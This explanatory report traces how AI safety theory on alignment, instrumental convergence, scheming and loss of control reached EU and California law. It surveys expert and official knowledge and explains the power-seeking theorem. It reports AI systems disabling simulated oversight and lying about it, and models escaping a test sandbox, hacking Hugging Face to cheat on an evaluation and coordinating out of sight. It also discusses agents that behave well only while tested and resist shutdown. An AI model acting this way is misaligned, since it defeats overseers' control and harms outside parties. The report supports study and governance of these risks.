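# From AI Safety Theory to Regulation: Communication, Expert Advice and Early Consultation

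## What does it take to turn AI safety theory into rules?

AI safety theory consists of arguments and formal results about how AI systems, including ones nobody has built yet, would behave and how people could make them safe. Some of it now appears in official documents. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, has a companion code of practice that lists four "systemic risks", the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. One of the four is loss of control, an idea from this theory. California's SB 53 requires developers of such models to disclose their safety plans and report incidents. Several AI companies have also written parts of the theory into their own policies.

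Turning an argument about future machines into a legal duty requires a rule that specifies who must act, when, and what counts as compliance. Without those details, an inspector may have nothing to check, even if the argument is convincing. Someone with the power to adopt the rule also has to want it.

### What the theory claims

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a model rather than write out its behaviour line by line, and the training can go wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward a goal that only imperfectly matches the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that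 an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Second, the model may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means. An agent cannot finish its task once someone switches it off, and it can usually do more with money, computing power and access than without them. Staying on and gaining resources therefore help with almost any goal, and an agent that plans well enough will pursue both, even without malice. The thesis applies only to what *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls "a sufficiently goal-directed agent", and much of the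 dispute is about whether today's kind of AI is, or will become, one.

Bengio and colleagues define deceptive behaviour as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own aims and actions. This definition covers only outputs and their effects, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a machine has a mind. The form that worries safety researchers most is scheming, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines as "covert pursuit of misaligned goals while maintaining appearances of alignment". Laboratories have produced crude cases of deception. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Uuk and colleagues count such artificial prompting as a reason for caution, because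 the model may be matching a pattern in the prompt rather than pursuing a goal.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Published definitions differ enough to matter legally, since a routine failure could meet the loosest and fall far short of the strictest. Uuk and colleagues say loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the stricter wording because it excludes everything short of catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively cede control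 and no system resists them.

A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but with enough safeguards, developers might also keep a misaligned one under control. Bengio and colleagues write that control would fail only if three conditions coincided: the system is able to undermine control, it tends to use that ability, and its setting gives it the access to do harm. The setting is probably the easiest of these to write rules about, because a rule can specify what a system is permitted to do, such as move money or run code.

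### Four kinds of governance framework

A governance framework is any document that sets duties for AI developers. The most binding kind is a statute, which a legislature writes and which applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. Major legislation usually takes years, as Bengio and colleagues point out, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Drafters must also choose between detailed rules and broad principles. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) explain in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* that detailed rules are clear but go out of date, while principles stay flexible but different readers apply them differently.

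One way round this is to keep the statute general and put the detail in a code of practice. The EU's code for general-purpose AI appeared on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and companies have a reason to sign because the European Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way to show compliance. It also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. Under the timetable, the Commission's AI Office could enforce them a year later for new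 models and two years later for existing ones.

Technical standards are agreed methods for measuring something or running a process, written by expert committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. A standard has no binding force unless a law or contract refers to it. Few such standards exist yet for the most capable AI models, and Bengio and colleagues list limited standardisation among the reasons compliance is hard to assess.

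A company writes its own safety policy and can rewrite it. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Many of the actions in these policies are if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must tighten security and monitor the model's use. The policies also use terms close to those of AI safety theory. In early 2026, Google DeepMind's policy had a category for misalignment and instrumental reasoning, and those of xAI and the South Korean company Naver explicitly covered loss of control. But enforcement was weak. No standardised external audit existed at that time, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. SB 53 sets transparency requirements for these policies, so a voluntary commitment can now bring a legal duty to disclose.

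### Why research and policy miss each other

Scholars have asked since the 1970s why officials use so little research. Almost all their evidence comes from health, the environment and social policy, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

In 1979, Nathan Caplan argued that policymakers and academics form "two communities". *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* summarises his view as saying that they follow different rules, speak different languages and respond to different rewards. If that is right, producing more research will change little, but contact between the groups, a shared vocabulary and career rewards for people who cross over should help. Even the word "theory" can cause confusion. *Winning Greater Influence for Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that the public takes it to mean a claim without tested evidence, which is awkward for anyone explaining AI safety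 theory to a ministry.

Lomas (2007), in *The in-between world of knowledge brokering*, adds that researchers and officials misunderstand each other's work. Researchers think of a decision as a single event and wait for the result, while officials think of research as a ready-made product and then find that it doesn't fit their needs. Decision-making and research are both long processes, and Lomas argues for connecting them while they are still under way.

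Caplan's account has critics, and scholars still disagree about why demand for research is so low. The account also leaves out AI companies, which belong to neither community but build the most capable models, keep some of them in-house and hold much of the evidence about them.

David Guston, a scholar of science policy, looked for the remedy in institutions. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) defines a boundary organisation as one that does three things. It creates opportunities to make and use things that scientists and officials can each put to their own purposes. It involves people from both sides, along with professional mediators. It is also accountable to each side separately, so it cannot drift far towards either. The workshop hypothesised that knowledge would pass more easily between scientists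 and officials where such organisations exist, but it looked for plausible cases rather than testing the idea.

One of its cases is the Health Effects Institute. In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry were fighting over emissions standards and the science behind them. The institute took equal funding from both, about $3 million each, and had an independent board. One committee chose and oversaw the studies, and another reviewed the results and published its critique alongside them. This balance gave the institute credibility, but when the National Academy of Sciences examined it in 1993, the Academy found that its research was high quality but lacked relevance and did not arrive when regulators needed it.

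Political balance also does not guarantee that an advisory body will survive. The Office of Technology Assessment analysed technical questions for the US Congress, answered to both parties and had a reputation for neutrality. A new Republican majority still abolished it in 1995, mainly as a gesture of budget discipline.

Knowledge brokering assigns particular people to connect research with its users. *Knowledge brokering* (Ward, House and Hamer, 2009) distinguishes three versions of the role: finding and managing knowledge, linking researchers with users, and training users to handle research themselves. If this approach is right, sustained personal contact will achieve more than documents, especially when it starts before the research is finished. The Canadian Health Services Research Foundation, which Lomas ran, applied this idea by requiring every project it funded to include decision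 makers from the health service as co-investigators and to raise half its funding from a health service organisation.

Lomas reports that 21% of managers entering the foundation's training programme said they used research in their daily work most or all of the time, and that 50% said so two years later. These figures are self-reported and come from the head of the organisation that trained the managers. Outside reviewers were less positive. *Exploring the function and effectiveness of knowledge brokers* (Bornbaum, Kornas and colleagues, 2015) gathered 22 studies from health settings, examined outcomes in eight of them, judged only two of those eight rigorous enough, and called the evidence inconclusive. A newer review of 16 studies, discussed in *Translating evidence into policy and practice* (Boaz, 2023), found a clear effect in half of the relevant randomised trials.

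Brokering sometimes works in health, where brokers can often take tested findings to people who treat patients. A broker for AI safety theory would often be conveying arguments about systems that do not exist yet, which seems unlikely to be easier. Brokers and institutions can also be combined. *Do we need "more research" or better implementation through knowledge brokering?* recommends placing brokers in either research institutions or boundary organisations, and having them take questions back to researchers as well as findings to officials.

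### Three tasks under one word

Turning AI safety theory into rules is usually called "translation". It involves making an idea understood, turning it into a duty that someone can check, and getting it adopted. Success at one of these tasks is only weak evidence of success at the others.

Loss of control, for example, is an idea a minister can grasp quickly, and the EU's code requires signatories to assess the risk. An official can check that a company has carried out an assessment, but checking whether the assessment is right is much harder. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that bear on the risk, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each test measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold in real use. No study scored high on real use. They concluded that the evidence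 makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. The systems covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade may not fit newer models. Even a regulator who fully understood the idea would have found no test in those studies that could settle whether a given model was safe in this respect.

The EU adopted the duty to assess anyway, so the three tasks need not come in order. One argument for adopting the duty first is that it gives companies and regulators a reason to build better tests. But it could also produce a lot of paperwork about tests that measure the wrong thing.

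Caplan's account and knowledge brokering deal mostly with understanding. Guston's account is more useful for creating duties that someone can check, because it centres on shared objects. His example is a patent, which a scientist can use to establish priority and a politician can use to measure the productivity of research. A model evaluation, meaning a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, could be shared in the same way. A researcher could use the score to learn about a capability, and a regulator could use it as the trigger for a duty. This only works if the score means roughly the same thing to both.

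Whether a rule is adopted also depends on competition. Bengio and colleagues describe companies that risk losing market share if they delay a release for more testing, and governments that treat AI as a strategic asset and worry about rivals who accept fewer limits. These pressures remain even when officials understand a proposed rule and an inspector could check compliance.

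## How well do AI experts and officials know the theory?

Governments often ask AI researchers for advice about AI, but many of these researchers do not know AI safety theory well. Researchers can build models without knowing the arguments about how future models might behave. Officials probably know even less, though the evidence about them is older and less direct.

### What AI researchers know

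*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how well they knew particular terms. ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also contacted around 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% did safety research. These percentages match whole numbers of people only if 86 respondents answered the question, so the sample probably included just eight safety researchers.

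Each respondent rated their familiarity with eight terms, four from machine learning and four from safety theory, on a five-point scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, and know it well. For instrumental convergence, 63% chose one of the two lowest answers, about 16% knew a little, and 21% chose one of the two highest. Field mistakenly writes in his abstract that only 21% "had heard of" the term, but everyone above the lowest point on the scale had heard of it. That is at least 37% of respondents, and it could be a good deal higher because he doesn't separate the two lowest answers.

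A third of respondents were unfamiliar with the alignment problem, meaning they gave one of the two lowest answers. 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), and 77% with coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). Respondents knew machine learning better, but 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation and 41% with Markov random fields, two terms Field took from Stanford courses. Experts often don't know specialist terms even in their own field, so the 63% figure is less striking than it first looks.

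People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% hardly knew the term, at least 14% must have done both. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They avoided jargon by summarising the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system will carry out a request to the letter even when the result is not what the person wanted. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but most did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

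Field also asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, and the answers clustered. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They also knew the safety terms better and wanted slower development.

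These are patterns in the answers, though, and he did not sort people into two camps. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a risk deserves professional attention and still find the alarm about it excessive.

### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

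Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it, in which case better explanations should change minds. But the correlations behind his suggestion are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

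Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the familiar group had only about 25 members, probably including most of the safety researchers, who rejected the statement far more firmly than academics or industry staff did. A handful of safety researchers could therefore account for much of the gap.

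Lack of concern could also cause unfamiliarity, since someone who hears the basic claim and finds it silly has little reason to read further. One sceptic in the survey wrote that current methods do not lead to general AI, and another objected to extrapolating from a trend line as if it could never level off.

The one part of the study that could separate cause from correlation was a reading experiment. The survey software randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts:

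- an essay in which Russell summarises the alignment problem
- a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which is mostly about technologies other than AI
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future
- a WIRED news article about AI that avoids existential risk, as a baseline

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and very different texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. Field takes the small shifts as a sign that people hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. That is possible, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. A study of that size could detect only a large effect, so the result is weak evidence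 against the idea that explanation changes minds.

As Field acknowledges, experts who were already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. If so, the profession as a whole knows even less than his figures suggest. Such selection could also distort the link between familiarity and concern. If well-informed sceptics tended not to respond, informed experts as a group would look more worried than they are.

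There is some evidence that researchers who object to a survey's framing choose not to answer it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues and declined to take part. He thought many of them assumed an existential-risk perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it.

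Two people are too few to show much about thousands. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the topic in advance. They got a 15% response rate and found that most groups responded at similar rates. In their much larger sample, researchers who had thought more about AI risks also gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This supports the correlation Field found, but its cause is still uncertain. The Grace data are three years old. The project's leader says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that results from a 2024 round are "coming soon".

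Interviews with researchers who know the ideas show that familiarity does not produce agreement, even if unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They found 15 of the 25 through publications or conference workshops on related topics, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and almost all favoured transparency measures. But the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, and the group split over whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them.

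Many AI researchers think instead that the people who worry about AI risk lack knowledge. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research to a large extent or almost entirely. These respondents may have been thinking of the general public, but the safety researchers in Field's sample did know slightly less about machine learning than the rest of the sample.

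### What officials know

Nobody seems to have asked officials about a comparable list of terms. The closest study is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Asked whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, 52% said no and 30% said yes. Most expected AI to increase surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarisation (59%).

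Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Officials were evidently willing to support regulating a technology they felt they did not understand. The surveys are now mainly of historical interest, and they measured how informed officials felt rather than what they knew.

Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a newer, much smaller poll, an anonymous survey that 40 Ohio legislators answered in March 2026. Most used AI in their work. Among Democrats, 73% (probably 11 people) wanted the federal government to regulate AI. Republicans leaned towards state regulation, and about a quarter of them were undecided. The poll had no questions about safety theory.

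Official reports are better evidence of which risks policymakers consider, at least officially. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of those had published reports between 2020 and 2025. They listed every risk in the 18 reports and compared the list with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 documents.

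| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
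| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

(For cyberattacks and weapons, Migineishvili and colleagues give 13% in their text. The 16% in their table is more likely to be right, because it fits three reports out of 18 and 13% fits no whole number.)

None of the committees' reports mentioned the central worry of AI safety theory, that a system might pursue its own goals against people's wishes. The committees mentioned discrimination and misinformation about as often as the literature does, so they were not ignoring research in general. Many used terms such as "high-risk" and "misuse" without defining them, and some never defined AI.

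The comparison has limits. Migineishvili and colleagues point out that the repository's documents were selected because they classify AI risks, while a committee may have had other aims. Eleven of the 18 committees aimed to promote economic growth and ten to improve government services. Such a committee has little reason to discuss instrumental convergence, even if its members know the term. The theory can also reach a state by other routes. California's 2023 report was among the 18, and the state still passed its disclosure law, SB 53, afterward.

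The choice of witnesses may have mattered too. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. In Field's survey, 70% of academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence. If the committee's university participants were similar, the subject may not have come up.

More recent expert opinion also differs from the committees' list. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic steps to reduce the risks, the experts judged five of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe, a threshold far below extinction. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks,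 environmental harm, centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment. Only the last appeared in more than a fifth of the state reports. But AI pursuing its own goals is not among the five either, so on that risk the committees were closer to these experts' near-term priorities than the table suggests.

### Why the theory travelled badly

Much of AI safety theory developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Many researchers still publish first, or only, on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Even people who work on alignment professionally have to earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum. An AI researcher who reads only conference papers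 could easily miss the work on these forums.

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who co-wrote the interview study, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

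Vocabulary is a further barrier. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that even neighbouring fields share terms such as "alignment" but differ in motivation and scope. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential earlier paper, turned the philosophical worries into five technical problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Machine learning researchers seem to prefer this kind of writing. Vael Gates, cited by Field, interviewed around 100 AI experts and found that they preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical material.

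He also cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineers, who reason from the failures of existing systems, and philosophers, who reason about the limiting case of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that no current system could act out. Someone trained in engineering may not see a philosophical argument as evidence at all.

Many academics also distrusted the people making the arguments. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how you feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

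Much of the field's funding comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is the main funder of Transformer. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it helped pay for the survey by Grace and colleagues. Some critics of the survey told Scientific American that such funding may have shaped its questions. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

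Safety researchers have good reasons for discussing their work on forums instead of going through journals. Peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to write their reviews. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in any other field. Forum discussion is quick, detailed and free to read. Machine learning researchers in general now post papers online before review too.

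This is a good argument for skipping peer review, but a weaker one for writing mainly for insiders. A preprint written in ordinary machine learning terms takes somewhat longer to write than a forum post, but far more of the field would probably read it. Of the reasons Krueger heard, only being busy has much to do with speed.

The isolation also harms research. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, keep rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers warned that studies of scheming could repeat the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the apes' behavior.

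Academic interest has grown quickly. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra now calls the subject "super, super hot". More researchers will know the theory, but many newcomers will learn it inside the network that academics distrusted, because much of MATS's money comes from the same small group of donors.

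## How did "loss of control" get from theory into law?

California law now treats an AI model that evades its developer's control as a possible cause of catastrophe. The same idea appeared in a 2008 conference paper, in an argument about a chess robot. Legislators added thresholds of death and damage that the original argument lacked, and those thresholds largely determine which events a company must report.

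### From goals to means

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) considered a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Such a robot has reason to stay switched on and to gain extra computers, which would let it search more moves. It also has reason to protect its goal, because if someone rewrote it, the robot would stop pursuing chess wins, which is a bad result under its current goal. Omohundro concluded that without special precautions the robot would resist shutdown and try to break into other machines. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. He wrote the paper as a warning to designers and ended it by discussing how to build such systems well.

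In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It counters the objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also see that harming people is wrong. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with different final goals would adopt some of the same means, such as self-preservation, keeping their present goals and acquiring resources.

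But a stronger reason can outweigh an instrumental one. If an agent's final goal is to obey its operators, it has some reason to stay on and a better reason to switch off when they tell it to. A designer therefore needs only one safe goal, provided that training produces it, but in the coin experiment training produced a different goal.

Not everyone took the argument seriously. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, attributed to Omohundro the view that for goal-seeking systems the goal always justifies the means. That view fairly describes an agent that maximises only one goal, but it leaves open whether anyone will build one. Another early reply argued that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, since cooperation also helps with most goals. But cooperation is most useful among agents that need each other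 or can retaliate, so this reply is least reassuring about a system far more capable than the people around it.

### What the mathematics shows

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the claim informally, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) later proved a version of it mathematically. A small example illustrates most of the idea.

Suppose an agent can end up in one of four outcomes. Shutting down leads to A. Staying on lets the agent choose between B, C and D. The agent's goal is unknown, so draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and by symmetry each outcome has a 1/4 chance of carrying the highest reward. The probability that the best outcome is B, C or D, and so requires staying on, is

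1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4.

If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes and shutting down led to one, staying on would be best 99% of the time. Staying on is usually best because it leads to most of the outcomes, and no survival instinct is needed for this result.

The result depends heavily on how the rewards are drawn. If B, C and D always have the same reward, they count as a single outcome, and the probability that staying on is best falls to 1/2. If rewards are instead uniform between 0 and 1 and the designers add a bonus of 0.5 to shutting down, staying on is best only about 27% of the time. Designers who can shape the goal can therefore reverse the result, which is the kind of precaution Omohundro had in mind.

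The theorem does not need independent draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest reward lands on B, C or D. Turner and colleagues prove a general form of this count for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. If one action leaves open a copy of every option that another action leaves open, and more besides, the first action is optimal for most rearrangements of any reward function. In the video game Pac-Man, one of their examples, being caught by a ghost leads only to the "game over" state, so for most possible goals a patient player should avoid the ghosts, even if the goal has nothing to do with the usual score.

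They also define the power of a position as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged across many goals. If rewards in the small case are uniform between 0 and 1, "still on" has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three draws, and "shut down" has a power of 1/2.

The best action does not necessarily lead to the more powerful position. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because seeking power can be a detour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains the same example under the caption "Power-seeking is not necessarily convergently instrumental." The theorem therefore holds for environments with a particular structure, and applying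 it to the real world requires a separate argument that the world has that structure.

A bigger problem is that the theorem assumes an optimal agent, one that knows how its environment works and always takes the best action for its reward function. Nobody trains such agents. A trained model is whatever network scored well on the training tasks. It may be far from optimal, and it may have learned a collection of habits rather than a goal that it pursues across situations. Developers also don't choose rewards at random, and they can train a model to accept shutdown.

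Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to non-optimal decision procedures, provided that changing their settings can point them at many different outcomes. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár showed that a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation, under some simplifying assumptions. One was that the agent had learned a goal consistent with its training rewards, but much of the sceptics' disagreement is about whether training produces agents with goals. The mathematics makes it hard to dismiss instrumental convergence as science fiction, but a regulator can't use it to work out how likely any particular model is to resist its operators.

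### The case for a ban

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a ban, while many others who accept the argument want companies to test their models. The three-page article in Science, whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, is the most direct attempt to turn the theory into a rule.

The article is about long-term planning agents, which are systems designed to make plans and choose the one they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. The clearest case is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens the behaviour that earned it. If the agent's objective is to maximise its reward and people can withhold that reward, it has an incentive to remove their control if it gets the opportunity, because doing so would secure the reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that other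 long-term planning agents have the same incentive, since people who can intervene can obstruct almost any goal.

For a related reason, Cohen and colleagues think safety tests are unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable agents. An agent that plans well enough may work out that it is being tested. Behaving well until the test ends is then a good plan for almost any goal, including a dangerous one. Testers could make the test more realistic by giving the agent a real chance to escape, but that would make the test itself dangerous.

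The proposed rule would forbid developers from building such agents. It would also strictly control the resources needed to build them and require developers to report what they are making. Less capable planning systems would stay legal, as would capable systems that don't plan over long periods.

One difficulty is deciding which systems the ban covers. "Sufficiently capable" has no agreed measure, and a regulator would have to judge capability before the system exists, probably from the resources planned for building it. The category of long-term planning agents is also hard to define. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then often use reinforcement learning to make it better at long tasks. It is debatable whether the result is "designed" to prefer plans that serve a goal, and companies would have an incentive to argue that it is not.

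A deeper objection is that a developer could never show that an agent is safe by testing it, because under this argument good behaviour in a test is not evidence of safety. Someone who accepts the premises will attribute this to the nature of capable agents rather than to a flaw in the rule. But the ban then rests almost entirely on the theory, including its assumption that the system is a coherent planner. Other evidence might help, such as from examining a model's internal workings, if researchers can make those methods reliable enough.

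OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 two of its models had escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI staff later said that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement.

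The episode closely resembles the chess robot. A harmless goal, scoring well on a test, led to a break-in at another company. The episode also counts against the strongest form of the claim about tests, because the models misbehaved during the test and their developer found out. But the test itself was unsafe, which Cohen and colleagues had also feared. This is only one case, and a more capable model might have hidden its activity better.

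Neither the EU nor California adopted the ban. Both instead require companies to assess the risk, which in practice companies do largely through the kind of testing that Cohen and colleagues distrust.

### How the legal texts word the risk

The EU's wording came through diplomacy. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in recital 110 of the AI Act, which attributes them to "international approaches". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but imposes no duty of its own. Recital 110 also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. It doesn't explain why a model might escape control or what losing control would involve.

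The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, describes loss of control in Appendix 1 of its Safety and Security chapter as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists "power-seeking" and harmful resistance to goal modification among the tendencies that companies should consider. These come almost directly from Omohundro and Bostrom, and the Code is closer to the theory than any other text in this comparison.

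In California, AI company staff helped bring the idea to legislators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) began its analysis of a bill, SB 1047, with an open letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies warned of "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The state Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53.

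| Text | Status | How it words the risk | Harm it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 110 | In force, explanatory only | Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent | None |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 1 | Voluntary | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None |
| SB 1047, "critical harm" | Vetoed | A model acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime for a person | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage |
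| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | In force | A model evades the control of its developer or user | A foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53, loss-of-control incident | In force | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| SB 53, deception incident | In force | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

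SB 1047 handled the problem by borrowing from criminal law. Courts know what theft and assault are, so nobody would have to decide whether a model had a goal or what that goal was. But the test has little to do with control. It would cover a poorly supervised system that did exactly what its operator wanted. If a model escaped its developer's control without committing anything like a crime, the bill would cover it only through a catch-all clause for other grave harms.

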